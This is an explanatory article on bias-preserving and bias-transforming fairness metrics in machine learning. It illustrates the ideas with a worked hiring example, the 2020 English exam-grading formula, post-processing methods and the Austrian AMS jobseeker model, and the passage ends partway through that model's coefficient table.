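# Bias-preserving and bias-transforming interventions in machine learning: how they work and how they are justified

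## How past unfairness enters training data

Bias-preserving and bias-transforming interventions are two ways of dealing with the unfairness that a machine learning model picks up from records of past decisions. A bias-preserving intervention treats the recorded outcomes as correct and aims only to keep the model from adding mistakes of its own. A bias-transforming intervention treats the recorded outcomes as suspect, so somebody has to decide how far the model should depart from them. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell coined both terms in *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning*, which compares computer scientists' fairness measures with the aims of European Union non-discrimination law and observes that much of the field's effort had gone into bias-preserving interventions. Whether that was a mistake depends partly on how the unfairness got into the records, which can happen at more than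 one point.

### A hiring model

Suppose a firm wants software to help it choose among job applicants. It has a file on each past applicant, containing features and a label. Features are facts that a model can use as inputs, such as degrees, years of experience and test scores. The label is the recorded outcome that the model will learn to predict, in this case whether the firm hired the person. In supervised learning, a training program adjusts the model to bring its predictions as close to the labels as it can. The firm then runs the model on new applicants, who have no labels yet, and treats each prediction as advice to hire or reject.

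The files may also record a protected attribute, a characteristic such as sex or race for which law or morality restricts unequal treatment. The firm can then compare groups. A group's base rate is the share of its members with a positive label, so it describes past decisions. A group's selection rate is the share of its members who receive the favourable decision from the model.

To evaluate the model, the firm compares the model's choices with the labels. A chosen person counts as a true positive if their label is positive and a false positive if it is negative. The true positive rate is the share of positively labelled people whom the model chooses, and the false positive rate is the share of negatively labelled people whom it chooses. Both rates are calculated from the labels, so they are reliable only if the labels are correct.

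### From potential to decision

In *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016) distinguished three things that people often conflate: the quality a decision-maker cares about, the observable proxy for it, and the decision. For example, an employer wants to know how well an applicant understands the job, and looks at years of experience. They call the quality itself a construct, and it can't be observed directly. Much of the disagreement about fairness measures comes from opposing assumptions about how accurately the proxy reflects the construct.

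Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2020), in *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*, add an earlier stage. Following the philosopher John Rawls, they distinguish a person's innate potential from the abilities the person has developed by the time of applying. Both papers discuss stand-ins mostly in terms of features such as a CV. Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues (2024), in *The Neutrality Fallacy*, point out that the label is a stand-in too, since a firm that trains a model on "was hired" is using it in place of "was suitable". The whole chain then runs from potential to ability (the construct), then to the recorded label, and then to the model's decision.

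Hertweck and colleagues use the term "life's bias" for inequalities that arise as people's potential develops into ability. Schools differ in quality, and parents differ in income and connections, so two people with the same potential can apply to a firm with different skills. Gender stereotypes can have the same effect. Hertweck and colleagues leave open whether every such inequality is an injustice.

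Measurement bias occurs when the gap between a construct, such as ability, and the label used to measure it is larger for one group than for another. Weerts and colleagues give the example of a recruiter who is slower to see ambition or self-confidence in a woman than in a man. If the recruiter therefore rejects a capable woman, the model learns from that rejection as if it were correct. Outside hiring, arrest records are a poor measure of crime where the police watch some racial groups more closely than others, and healthcare spending is a poor measure of medical need where some groups have trouble getting care.

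The way a model is trained can also introduce bias. Training usually minimises errors over the whole data set, so if a minority's data follow a different pattern, a simple model may fit the majority well and the minority poorly. Wachter and colleagues call this kind of failure technical bias, because it was not in the data to begin with, and call the inequalities already present in the data social bias.

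Deleting the protected attribute from the data is an obvious but weak remedy. If sex predicts the label, for example, a learning algorithm will tend to find other features that carry the same information. Weerts and colleagues note that removing those features too can harm the model's performance.

### The example in numbers

Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women applied to the firm in the past, of whom 500 men and 400 women were suitable. The firm hired all 500 suitable men, 300 of the suitable women and nobody unsuitable, so it turned away 100 suitable women. Another 100 women would have been suitable if they had received the same training as the men.

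| | Men, of 1,000 | Women, of 1,000 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable, had training been equal | 500 | 500 | none |
| Suitable in fact | 500 | 400 | 10 points |
| Hired, according to the labels | 500 | 300 | 20 points |

The base rates are 50% and 30%. Half of that 20-point gap comes from prejudice in the labels (measurement bias), and the other half comes from unequal training (life's bias).

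The firm now wants to use a model to fill 800 places from a new pool with the same make-up. A model that reproduced the old decisions perfectly would choose 500 men and 300 women, but real models are less exact. Suppose the firm tests one on the old files and it selects 530 men, 480 of whom have a positive label, and 270 women, 240 of whom have one. The true positive rate is 96% for men and 80% for women, and the false positive rate is 10% for men and about 4% for women. The selection rates are 53% and 27%, so the model has widened the gap from 20 points in the old decisions to 26.

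A bias-preserving intervention targets the disparity that the model added. The disagreement is over the 20 points, and whether the 10 that come from prejudiced labels should be treated the same way as the 10 that come from unequal training. The labels can't settle this. Of the 270 women the model picked, 30 count as false positives, but some or all of them could be among the 100 suitable women whom the firm wrongly rejected. If so, the model's score fell even though it was right about them.

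A real firm would see only the bottom row of the table. As Weerts and colleagues stress, nobody can tell from the data alone how much of an association between sex and the label reflects prejudice and how much reflects real inequality in skills. The evidence has to come from elsewhere, and employers rarely have evidence as clear as that in their healthcare example. There, research documenting unequal access to care would suggest that past spending understates some patients' needs, while a close match between predicted spending and the number of a patient's chronic conditions would be some reassurance that it does not.

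### The 2020 exam grades in England

The best-known system to take the past as its standard was a statistical formula much simpler than most machine learning. In March 2020 the British government cancelled that summer's school exams, including A levels, because of the coronavirus pandemic. Pupils in England usually take A levels at 18, and university places depend on the results. The education minister directed the exam regulator, Ofqual, to oversee a system of calculated grades whose distribution would be similar to that of earlier years.

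Teachers sent in the grade they expected each pupil to get and a ranking of the pupils in each subject. Their grades were generous and, according to the executive summary of Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020), would have raised the share of A*, the top A-level grade, from 7.7% to 13.9% in one year. So Ofqual standardised them. For each school and subject, its model predicted how many pupils in the 2020 class would get each grade. It based this on the grades the school's pupils had achieved in recent years (three years for A levels), those pupils' earlier exam results, and the earlier exam results of the 2020 class. The teachers' rankings then determined which pupils got which grades.

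In symbols, the predicted share of a class reaching a given grade was

P = c + r(q − p)

where c is the share of the school's past pupils who reached that grade, q is the share that national patterns would lead one to expect from this year's class given its earlier results, p is the same expectation for the school's past classes, and r is the proportion of pupils whose earlier results Ofqual could trace (the lower of the past and current figures). The full report from Ofqual works through a school with 35 pupils in a subject. In the past 6.7% of its pupils had earned an A*. The 2020 class was a little stronger on paper, so the prediction became 6.7 + 0.89 × (6.5 − 5.2), or about 7.9%. That comes to three pupils out of 35. The three whom the teachers had ranked highest got an A*, the next five an A, and so on down to the pupil in 35th place, who got a U, for ungraded. A later national adjustment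 could move pupils who were close to a boundary.

Under the formula, a school's past results capped its pupils' grades. Suppose nobody at a school had earned an A* in three years, so that c is zero, and one brilliant pupil joins a class of 30 that otherwise resembles its predecessors. In the subject that Ofqual used as its illustration, 36.1% of pupils in the top tenth by earlier results went on to an A*. Her presence therefore adds roughly a third of one A* to the forecast for the class, which rounds to zero. Even if her teachers rank her first, she gets only the best grade in the forecast, which is below an A*. Her own earlier results did not decide her grade, and Ofqual said explicitly that they were not meant to.

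Ofqual knew about such pupils. *Standardisation of grades in general qualifications in summer 2020*, its later study of outliers, calls the public's concerns "well founded". Ofqual's screening methods flagged 0.3% to 0.4% of entries as possible cases, but Ofqual could not establish which of those grades were wrong and left them to appeals. Pupils in small classes, by contrast, tended to benefit, because the model gave more weight to the teachers' generous grades where a school had fewer than 15 pupils in a subject. Private schools gained in particular.

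Almost 40% of teachers' assessments in England were lowered by a grade or more, the trade publication Research Live reported in *Statistics body calls for exam results review*. Fierce protests followed, and within days Ofqual gave every pupil the higher of the teacher's grade and the calculated grade.

The evidence that the model hit poorer pupils hardest is more mixed than Wachter and colleagues suggest. They write that poorer pupils and those from ethnic minorities lost disproportionately. The transcript of a hearing in the House of Commons Education Committee's *The Impact of Covid-19 on education and children's services* (2020) gives official figures for grades C and above: the difference between teachers' grades and calculated ones was 10.42% for pupils from lower socio-economic groups and 8.34% for those from higher ones. But Ofqual's *Differences between CAGs and final grades by socio-economic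 group* (2020) reports larger cuts for better-off pupils at A and A*. Ofqual's witnesses told the committee that the right comparison was with previous years, not with teachers' grades. They said each group's results had changed about as little as they usually do from year to year, which in their view meant that the process was not biased.

That reply shows what the designers were testing for. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence* (2021) reviewed the grading models used across the United Kingdom. It found that schools' past grades, a major input, would have contained known differences in attainment between groups, and that the regulators based their equality checks on the premise that those gaps should not widen. The gaps did not widen, but a model that copied an old gap in full would pass the same check, as would a hiring model that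 chose 500 men and 300 women.

Wachter and colleagues say that in this sense the algorithm worked as designed. Ofqual's chair, Roger Taylor, came close to agreeing. In a written statement to the committee, which Ofqual (2020) published, he said the approach lost public confidence even while "operating exactly as we had intended it to". Going back to teachers' grades removed the cap but, Wachter and colleagues add, did not address the reasons some schools had poor results.

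### Two ideas of equality and two kinds of discrimination

Lawyers distinguish between formal and substantive equality. Formal equality means treating like cases alike, regardless of how they came to be alike or unlike. A firm that hired exactly the 500 men and 400 women who were suitable would satisfy formal equality. Substantive equality means taking account of existing disadvantage so that people have equal chances in practice. By that standard, the 100 women who missed out on training still have a complaint.

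Wachter and colleagues associate formal equality with keeping the status quo as the baseline. This seems a little hasty in the hiring example, because the firm did not treat the 100 suitable women it rejected like the suitable men. Weerts and colleagues instead place correcting measurement bias closer to formal equality, and correcting for unequal circumstances under substantive equality.

European Union law prohibits direct and indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination is treating a person less favourably because of a protected attribute, for example when a recruiter marks an applicant down for being a woman. Legal scholars usually connect the ban on direct discrimination with formal equality.

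Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral rule or practice puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage. A minimum height for a job, for example, excludes more women than men. Setting a new employee's pay by her previous salary can carry an old pay gap into a new job. Banning such practices only partly advances substantive equality, because an employer may defend a practice as a necessary and proportionate way to pursue a legitimate aim. Physical requirements for firefighters can pass that test. Wachter and colleagues expect most discrimination by algorithms to be indirect, since models work through proxies. If a model without access to applicants' sex still chose 500 men and 300 women, a rejected woman could point to the disparity. Once she had made an initial case, the firm would have to rebut it or justify the practice.

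## The test that separates bias-preserving from bias-transforming metrics

A rejected woman who complains that the model chose 500 men and 300 women is comparing selection rates. The firm could instead compare error rates and reply that, judged against its own files, the model made no mistakes about either group. Both are using a fairness metric, a formula that compares how a model treats different groups, but they reach opposite conclusions about the same 2,000 decisions.

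Wachter and colleagues proposed sorting fairness metrics by whether a perfect classifier, meaning a model that reproduces every recorded label, always satisfies them. A metric is bias-preserving if a perfect classifier satisfies it whatever the data, and bias-transforming if a perfect classifier can fail it. One can run the test by replacing the model's decision with the label in the metric's formula and checking whether the result is true for any data.

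No real firm has a perfect classifier, but Wachter and colleagues chose it for the test because it is the ideal that engineers work towards. A metric is easy to satisfy if nothing else matters, since a model that rejects everybody has the same selection rate for every group. Engineers therefore look for the most accurate model that satisfies the metric. A bias-preserving metric never rules out a perfect classifier.

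### Four metrics put to the test

Y is the label (1 if the firm hired the person, 0 if not), Ŷ is the model's decision, and A is the protected attribute. P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) is the probability that the model chooses a person, given that the person belongs to group a. Each formula below must hold for every pair of groups a and b.

Demographic parity means equal selection rates:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b)

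Replacing Ŷ with Y turns this into a statement that the base rates are equal. In the firm's files they are 50% and 30%, so a perfect classifier fails. A perfect classifier would pass on a data set whose base rates happened to match, which is why the definition needs the word "always".

Equalized odds comes from Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = b), for y = 1 and for y = 0

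The formula compares true positive rates when y = 1 and false positive rates when y = 0. For a perfect classifier, Ŷ equals Y, so the true positive rate is 1 and the false positive rate is 0 in every group, and the formula is always satisfied. Equal opportunity, from the same paper, requires only the y = 1 condition, so a perfect classifier always satisfies it too.

Calibration applies to models that produce a score R instead of a plain yes or no:

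P(Y = 1 | R = r, A = a) = P(Y = 1 | R = r, A = b), for every score r

A perfect classifier gives a score of 1 to everyone with a positive label and 0 to everyone else. These scores are calibrated in every group, so calibration is bias-preserving too.

### The label as a reason for unequal treatment

Conditional demographic parity allows selection rates to differ overall, provided they are equal among people who are alike in some chosen respect C:

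P(Ŷ = 1 | C = c, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | C = c, A = b), for every value c

Conditional demographic parity becomes equalized odds when C is the label Y. Wachter and colleagues base much of their criticism on this equivalence. Under conditional demographic parity, any remaining gap between groups is due entirely to differences in C, so whoever uses the metric has to name C and can expect to defend it. An accounting firm could quite easily defend using "holds an accounting qualification" as C. A firm that adopts equalized odds is using "is someone we hired, according to our files", usually without noticing that it made a choice. Wachter and colleagues argue that under European law, the firm could then have to justify the disparity.

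The model that copies the record hires 500 men and 300 women, all of them suitable, and again rejects 100 suitable women.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 50% | 30% |
| Positively labelled people whom the model chooses | 100% | 100% |
| Suitable people whom the model chooses | 100% | 75% |
| Chosen people who are suitable | 100% | 100% |
| Rejected people who are suitable | 0% | 14% |

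The second and third rows both use the equal opportunity formula. The model makes no errors when judged against the labels, but it misses a quarter of the women who are really suitable.

The fourth row shows predictive parity, which compares how often the people selected from each group turn out to deserve selection. The copying model satisfies it even when measured against real suitability, because the old recruiters never hired anyone unsuitable. If prejudice consists of rejecting suitable people, looking only at those who were hired will not reveal it. The evidence is in the bottom row, which a real firm would not have in its records.

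### Twenty metrics

Wachter and colleagues applied their test to 20 metrics from a 2018 survey by Sahil Verma and Julia Rubin. They write, in both the preprint and the published article, that 13 of the metrics are bias-preserving, but in their table only 11 have a tick. Seven have a cross, and two have a star, which means that they are bias-preserving only if perfect prediction is possible without using the protected attribute.

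One starred metric, causal discrimination, requires that the decision stay the same when only the protected attribute in a person's file changes. The other, fairness through unawareness, requires that the model not use the attribute at all. Suppose a man and a woman submitted files that were identical except for sex, and a recruiter hired the man and rejected the woman. A model can reproduce both labels only by using sex, so a perfect classifier would violate both metrics. The two starred metrics are therefore bias-transforming by the strict definition, so 11 is the better count.

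One of the 11 is doubtful, because treatment equality compares the ratio of false negatives (positively labelled people whom the model rejects) to false positives, and for a perfect classifier that ratio is zero divided by zero. The appendix also prints some formulas under the wrong names. For example, its formula for predictive parity is the one that *Debiasing classifiers* (2020) correctly lists as equality of opportunity. These errors don't change the classification, since all the metrics involved pass the test. On any of these counts, at least half of the survey's metrics take the labels as given.

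A count of published definitions is weak evidence about what companies do, though. In hiring, bias-transforming metrics may even be more common. *The Conflict Between Algorithmic Fairness and Non-Discrimination* (Poe and El Mestari, 2024) cites an investigation of commercial applicant-screening systems in which the most common metric was a ratio of selection rates, a version of demographic parity.

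### The impossibility theorems

COMPAS is a tool that predicts whether defendants will be arrested again. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica accused its maker, Northpointe, of racial bias. As Hertweck and Räz (2022) summarise the dispute in *Gradual (In)Compatibility of Fairness Criteria*, ProPublica compared Black and white defendants with the same later arrest record and argued that the tool violated a version of equalized odds. Northpointe replied that its scores were equally accurate for both groups, which is a version of calibration. Mathematicians and computer scientists then proved that, outside special cases, no model can satisfy both criteria when the groups have different base rates.

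The reason is short enough to write out. Among the people a model chooses from a group, the odds of a positive label are

(true positive rate ÷ false positive rate) × (base rate ÷ (1 − base rate))

Suppose the hiring firm achieves equalized odds, with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 5% for both sexes. The first bracket is then 18 for both. The second is 1 for men (500 positive labels to 500 negative) and about 0.43 for women (300 to 700). The model chooses 475 men, of whom 450 have a positive label, and 305 women, of whom 270 do. A chosen man is therefore more likely to have a positive label than a chosen woman (95% compared with 89%). The firm could equalise these shares only by making the error rates unequal.

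A perfect classifier is an exception because it has no false positives or false negatives. Whatever the base rate, everyone it chooses has a positive label and nobody it rejects has one. In *The impossibility of "fairness"*, Miconi (2017) proved a general version in which three families of metrics exclude one another when base rates differ, except for perfect predictors and trivial ones that give everybody the same answer. In a footnote, Miconi also raises the idea of checking a proposed fairness measure against a perfect predictor, four years before Wachter and colleagues based a classification on it.

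Wachter and colleagues conclude that choosing among bias-preserving metrics is an engineering decision about how to balance errors. The COMPAS dispute partly fits that description, since both sides took rearrest as the standard, despite its faults as a measure of crime. A tool that predicted every arrest correctly would have satisfied both ProPublica's metric and Northpointe's, and its predictions would have reproduced any unfairness in policing. But "engineering decision" understates the stakes, because real tools make mistakes and the choice of metric helps determine which people they misjudge.

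Better prediction can in principle remove the conflict between equalized odds and calibration, but not the one between demographic parity and unequal base rates. A model that reproduced the firm's labels perfectly would still be 20 points away from demographic parity, and its predictions could not get any more accurate.

### Disagreement over what the test means

Hardt and colleagues had used the same property to argue for equalized odds. They objected that demographic parity forbids the perfect predictor, which "can hardly be considered discriminatory as it represents the actual outcome". Their example was a loan, with a label recording whether the borrower defaulted. Unequal incomes may have influenced whether someone repaid, but repayment is still a fact about what happened after the loan, whereas "was hired" records what a recruiter thought. The argument is therefore fairly strong for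 labels like loan default but weak for labels like hiring.

The philosopher Tim Räz made the same distinction independently of the legal debate. In *Group Fairness*, posted in January 2021, the same month as the date on Wachter and colleagues' manuscript, he called metrics "conservative" if they hold under perfect prediction. He was defending demographic parity, and found the case against it made by Hardt and colleagues and others "rather weak". *Fair Models in Credit* (2023) explains that his term "non-conservative" refers to a forced change in the status quo.

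Poe and El Mestari use his vocabulary to argue the opposite. They say that forcing a hiring model to satisfy demographic parity when base rates differ is akin to a quota and amounts to "the purposeful underestimation of group disparities". In the running example, this is true of the half of the gap that reflects a real difference in skills, but not of the half that comes from prejudiced rejections. Poe and El Mestari do note that metrics that use the label assume somebody produced it objectively.

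Räz showed that making a model more accurate does not necessarily bring it closer to satisfying a conservative metric. The hiring firm's first model is an example. A model that rejects everyone is right about 60% of the 2,000 old files and satisfies equalized odds exactly. The firm's model was right about 92% of them but violated equalized odds, with true positive rates of 96% and 80%. Only 100% accuracy guarantees that a model satisfies a conservative metric.

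Hertweck and Räz explain this with a formula from information theory. Let I(X; Z) be the mutual information between two quantities, meaning how much knowing one tells you about the other, which is zero if they are unrelated. With R for the model's prediction, the distance from equalized odds is

I(R; A | Y) = I(R; A) + I(Y; R | A) − I(Y; R)

The last term is accuracy, so more accuracy shrinks the distance unless the other terms grow to offset it. The first term on the right, I(R; A), is the distance from demographic parity. The formula for calibration has I(A; Y) instead. Hertweck and Räz call this the "legacy" term because it depends only on the records, not on the model.

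They then trained models on three standard data sets, penalizing violations of one metric and measuring the effect on the others. Pushing a model towards demographic parity also moved it towards equalized odds, and vice versa, but pushing it towards their version of calibration did not help with equalized odds. Yet Wachter and colleagues' distinction groups equalized odds with calibration and puts demographic parity in the other category. The distinction is based on what each metric would lead to if prediction were perfect, and it is a poor guide to how imperfect models behave.

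### Limits of the distinction

A "bias-preserving" metric preserves the recorded gap exactly only when the classifier is perfect. Under equalized odds, the gap in selection rates equals the gap in base rates multiplied by the difference between the true and false positive rates. With a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%, the firm's 20-point gap becomes 0.85 × 20, or 17 points. Equalized odds therefore stops a model from widening the recorded gap, and an inaccurate model will narrow it, but only because of its errors.

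"Bias-transforming" has a different problem because it covers every metric that isn't bias-preserving. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that a class defined negatively will be less homogeneous. Theirs contains demographic parity, several metrics built on causal models of how a disparity arose, and a rule that similar people should get similar treatment. The definition would also admit a rule that the firm must select men at three times the rate of women, since a perfect classifier would fail that too. Failing the test shows that a metric can require a departure from the record, but not that the departure is an improvement. Wachter and colleagues warn that a bank that blindly enforced demographic parity could lend to people who can't repay and push some of them into bankruptcy.

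Conditional demographic parity can be close to bias-preserving or bias-transforming, depending on the condition. If the firm conditions on a professional certificate, it may have to depart far from its old decisions. If it conditions on the old recruiters' interview ratings, which largely determined who got hired, it will reproduce most of its old decisions. Wachter and colleagues concede that developers may pick whichever condition suits them, and recommend publishing the choice so that regulators and the people affected can challenge it.

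A bias-preserving metric can also produce different results if the label changes. Suppose the firm paid a panel to reassess its old applicants and replaced "was hired" with "was suitable". A perfect classifier would now choose 500 men and 400 women, and the model that copied the old record would fail equal opportunity. Changing the label halves the gap without changing the metric. A model could still satisfy equal opportunity with the remaining 10-point gap, which comes from unequal training. Under some assumptions about how the labels went wrong, equal opportunity can correct for the label errors even without relabelling.

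Better labels are hard to find. Wachter and colleagues point out that "passed probation", which looks more objective than "was hired", has problems too, because a hostile workplace can cause people to fail and applicants the firm rejected have no probation record. Missing outcomes for rejected applicants also make bias-preserving metrics difficult to check once a model is in use. Anyone with a list of decisions can calculate selection rates, but checking whether a bank's model satisfies equalized odds among new applicants requires knowing whether the rejected ones would have repaid. Often the only way to find out is to lend to some of them at random, which banks are unlikely to do. Claims that a system in use satisfies equalized odds are therefore usually based on old test data, which may no longer resemble current applicants.

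A metric is one part of an intervention. Poe and El Mestari distinguish measuring a gap in selection rates from constraining a model to close it. A firm might measure the gap, find that an unnecessary requirement causes some of it, and drop the requirement without setting a target for how many women it selects. Wachter and colleagues similarly say that the choice of metric matters less for diagnosis than for making decisions.

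The decision rule also matters. *On Prediction-Modelers and Decision-Makers* (2023) argues that fairness takes more than a fair prediction model, because someone still has to turn predictions into decisions. For example, an engineer could give a manager calibrated scores, which satisfy a bias-preserving metric, and the manager could then set a lower cut-off for women. Hiring would then depart from the historical record even though the scores preserve it.

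Later papers use the two terms differently. *Compatibility of Fairness Metrics with EU Non-Discrimination Laws* (2023) describes bias-transforming metrics as those that match decision rates between groups, which leaves out the causal ones. *Privilege Scores* (Bothmann, Boustani and colleagues, 2025) applies the terms to whole methods, and adds that bias-preserving methods assume a status quo free of discrimination. That assumption is not part of the test. A firm might know that its old recruiters were prejudiced and still use equalized odds, because it has no evidence of how many suitable women they turned away.

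## Interventions that take recorded outcomes as the standard

A firm can equalize error rates across groups without retraining its model. Hardt and colleagues showed how to reach equalized odds by adjusting the model's output afterwards, which is called post-processing. The firm works out the adjustment from labeled past records, but applying it to a new applicant requires only the model's output and the applicant's group.

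### Equal error rates by lottery

If the hiring firm's model answers only yes or no, the firm can still change the true and false positive rates by overruling some answers at random. Rejecting a tenth of the men the model chose cuts both of the men's rates by a tenth. Accepting a tenth of the women it rejected moves both of the women's rates a tenth of the way towards 100%.

Four probabilities describe any adjustment of this kind: the chance of a place for a man the model accepted, a man it rejected, a woman it accepted and a woman it rejected. Hardt and colleagues choose the four that minimise the expected loss from errors while keeping both error rates equal across the groups. If a wrong rejection harms the firm as much as a wrong acceptance, their method rejects about 16% of the men the model accepted and accepts about 4% of the women it rejected.

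| | Men, before | Men, after | Women, before | Women, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 96% | 81% | 80% | 81% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 8% | 4% | 8% |
| People chosen, of 1,000 | 530 | 446 | 270 | 302 |

The model now satisfies equalized odds, but mostly because men fare worse. About 84 men lose their places by random draw. The firm gives places to 32 women drawn at random from all the women the model rejected, so only about three of them have a positive label. Accuracy on the old files falls from 92% to 87%.

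A model that produces scores gives the firm more options, because the firm can set a different cut-off for each sex. Lowering a cut-off raises both the true and the false positive rate, and plotting the two rates for every possible cut-off gives the group's ROC curve. Equal opportunity only requires cut-offs that give both sexes the same true positive rate. Equalized odds requires the false positive rates to match too, so the firm needs a point that lies on both curves, and the curves may not cross anywhere useful. In that case, the firm needs two cut-offs for a group whose curve is too high. It accepts everyone above the upper cut-off, rejects everyone below the lower one, and decides at random for those in between. Predictions for every group are then no better than those for the group that the model predicts worst.

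Hardt and colleagues compared lending rules using 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, with race as the protected attribute. The label recorded whether a person fell at least 90 days behind on any account over the following 18 to 24 months. With a single cut-off for everyone, Black people who went on to pay their debts were much less likely to qualify for a loan than white or Asian people who did. The scores were also less accurate for minorities. A lender earned 99.3% of the maximum profit with the single cut-off, 92.8% with equal opportunity, 80.2% with equalized odds and 69.8% with demographic parity.

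Hardt and colleagues see some merit in that cost because it falls on the lender, who can reduce it by gathering better data, whereas a badly predicted borrower can do nothing. They also say that a lender should invest in better data first and use post-processing only when that is no longer an option. Their argument about cost is weaker in the hiring example, where much of the burden falls on the men who lose the lottery.

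### Recalibration by group

The same score from a model can also mean different things for different groups. If the model was trained mostly on men's files, 60% of men with a score of 0.6 might have a positive label, compared with 75% of women with that score. The firm can fix this with labelled files that it kept out of training. It groups the women in those files by score, finds the share with a positive label at each score, and replaces the score with that share, so a woman's 0.6 becomes 0.75. Then it does the same for men.

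Once a score is calibrated within each group, a single cut-off gives the most accurate decisions for both groups, though their error rates may still differ. Hardt and colleagues doubt that calibration protects anyone. In their view, it indicates that a score makes the best predictive use of the protected attribute, which is different from preventing discrimination based on that attribute.

Both methods correct errors that a model makes about a group for which it is less accurate. Weerts and colleagues argue that fixing unequal accuracy need not count as positive action, the European legal term for measures that favour a disadvantaged group. But neither method can detect errors in the labels, and both can make the effects of those errors worse.

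Suppose the firm finds a skills test that reveals exactly who is suitable, and trains a model to predict the old recruiters' decisions from the test result alone. The recruiters hired 800 of the 900 suitable people, so the model gives every suitable applicant a score of 0.89. Since they hired all the suitable men but only three quarters of the suitable women, recalibrating by group raises the suitable men's score to 1 and lowers the suitable women's to 0.75. Recalibration thus brings the recruiters' prejudice into a score that had treated equally suitable people alike.

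Equalized odds does no better here. If the firm chose everyone who passed the test, it would judge all 2,000 people correctly. Its files would still show 100 false positives, all women whom the old recruiters wrongly rejected. The method of Hardt and colleagues would equalise the false positive rates by giving places to about 71 unsuitable men. Equal opportunity does not constrain false positives, so it would leave the decisions unchanged.

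### Threshold adjustment on real data

In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, Narla (2026) tested the Fairlearn toolkit's ThresholdOptimizer, a widely available version of the threshold method. The eight evaluations covered criminal justice, income, law school, consumer loans, farm loans, health care, student performance and a benchmark collection. Two used the same law school data, so there were seven independent sources. Narla trained two or three standard types of model on each dataset, adjusted them with the ThresholdOptimizer, and measured the gap between the most and least favoured groups before and after.

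The gap in error rates narrowed in 15 of 21 combinations of model and data when equalized odds was the target. It narrowed in 12 of the 14 combinations where it started above 20 percentage points, but in only three of the seven where it started below 10. The gap fell from 53 points to less than one in one law school model, but rose from 7 to 18 in a farm loan model. Narla found a similar pattern with demographic parity as the target, and recommends checking how large a gap is before trying to remove it.

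Some of the failures reflect measurement more than the method. The criminal justice test data included seven Asian defendants and one Native American, and groups that small produced extreme rates. Leaving them out cut one model's initial gap from 100 points to 30. Three of the six failures involved random forests, a type of model that can nearly memorise its training data, and Narla had chosen the thresholds on that same data. Choosing thresholds on fresh records reversed two random forest failures under demographic parity, but Narla did not report the same check for equalized odds.

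An intervention can also narrow the gap between groups while greatly changing the predictions for everyone. After adjustment, one consumer loan model predicted default for about 40% of borrowers in every income band, up from under 4%, although only 20% of borrowers defaulted. Narla set the tool to maximise balanced accuracy, which probably caused part of the increase because it gives defaulters and non-defaulters equal weight however few defaulters there are.

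### Outcomes that nobody observes

All these tests used data with a label for everyone. A bank doesn't learn whether the applicants it rejects would have repaid, so it can miss a large gap in true positive rates between groups. Suppose it lends to 500 of 1,000 applicants in one group and 300 of 1,000 in another, and 90% of the borrowers in each group repay. If 50 of the rejected applicants in the first group and 30 in the second would have repaid, the true positive rate is 90% for both. If 270 of the rejected applicants in the second group would have repaid, instead of 30, that group's rate is only 50%, but the bank's records are the same.

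One way around this is to use labels from another source. The credit data that Hardt and colleagues used came from a credit bureau and covered defaults on any account, so a person whom one lender rejected could still have a label from debts owed to others, though a person with no credit history would not. But defaulting on any account is different from defaulting on a particular new loan. At the usual cut-off for the best loan rates, 18% of people defaulted on some account, while the chance of default on an individual new loan was about 2%.

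### Coins, rooms and base rates

Even complete and accurate labels do not settle which comparison matters. Brian Hedden's *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021) defends calibration, rather than equal error rates, as a criterion of fairness. In its example, each person has a coin marked with its true chance of landing heads and is in one of two rooms for no relevant reason. A predictor reads the mark, uses it as the person's score, and predicts heads if it is above 50%. This seems fair to everyone, since the predictor uses exactly the relevant fact about each coin and ignores the room.

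Yet the error rates can differ between rooms. For example, one room might have twelve coins marked 75% and eight marked 12.5%, while the other has ten marked 60% and ten marked 40%. On average, ten coins in each room land heads. The predictor correctly predicts heads for nine of those ten in the first room but only six in the second. It also wrongly predicts heads for three of the ten tails in the first room and four in the second. The scores are calibrated in both rooms. Hedden concludes that fairness does not require equal error rates but may require calibration.

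Viganò, Hertweck, Heitz and colleagues replied in *People Are Not Coins* (2022) that the example relies on information about each individual coin, while real models judge a person from data about other people. That is a fair objection to applying the result to hiring or credit. A simpler objection, and a more important one here, is that every flip in the example is recorded correctly. If a clerk in the second room wrote down a quarter of the heads as tails, a score calibrated to the clerk's records would give a coin with a 60% chance of heads only 45%. Hedden's argument supports calibration to what really happens, which may differ from what a label records. It still shows that unequal error rates alone don't prove that a prediction is unfair.

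In *Algorithmic Fairness and Base Rate Tracking* (2022), another philosopher, Benjamin Eva, proposed a different standard, which requires the gap between two groups' average scores to equal the gap between their base rates. The idea is that a model shouldn't treat groups as more different or more alike than they are. Calibrated scores always meet this standard, because each group's average score then equals its base rate. Uncalibrated scores can meet it too, for example if they are five points too high for everyone.

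Base rate tracking follows the recorded outcomes even more closely than equalized odds does. In the hiring files, it requires a 20-point gap between the groups' average scores, even if the model is inaccurate. If the firm learned that prejudice caused half of that gap and removed that half from the scores, the model would violate base rate tracking when judged by the labels but satisfy it when judged by real suitability. The principle is therefore plausible when the base rates are right, but the firm can't use it to check whether they are.

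### The Austrian jobseeker model

A forecast can be accurate about an unjust labour market, and its effects depend on how people use it. Austria's public employment service, AMS, planned that from January 2021 its advisers would use a model of each jobseeker's chances of finding work. *Das AMS-Arbeitsmarktchancen-Modell* (Holl, Kernbeiß and Wagner-Pinter, 2018) gives an example of the formula, which estimates the probability that a person will get at least 90 days of unsubsidised work within seven months. It adds up coefficients for the person's characteristics and converts the total, s, into a probability, 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˢ).

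| Characteristic | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Starting value | +0.10 |
| Woman | −0.14 |
| Care duties, counted only for women | −0.15 |
| Aged 50 or over | −0.70 |
| Health impairment | −0.67 |
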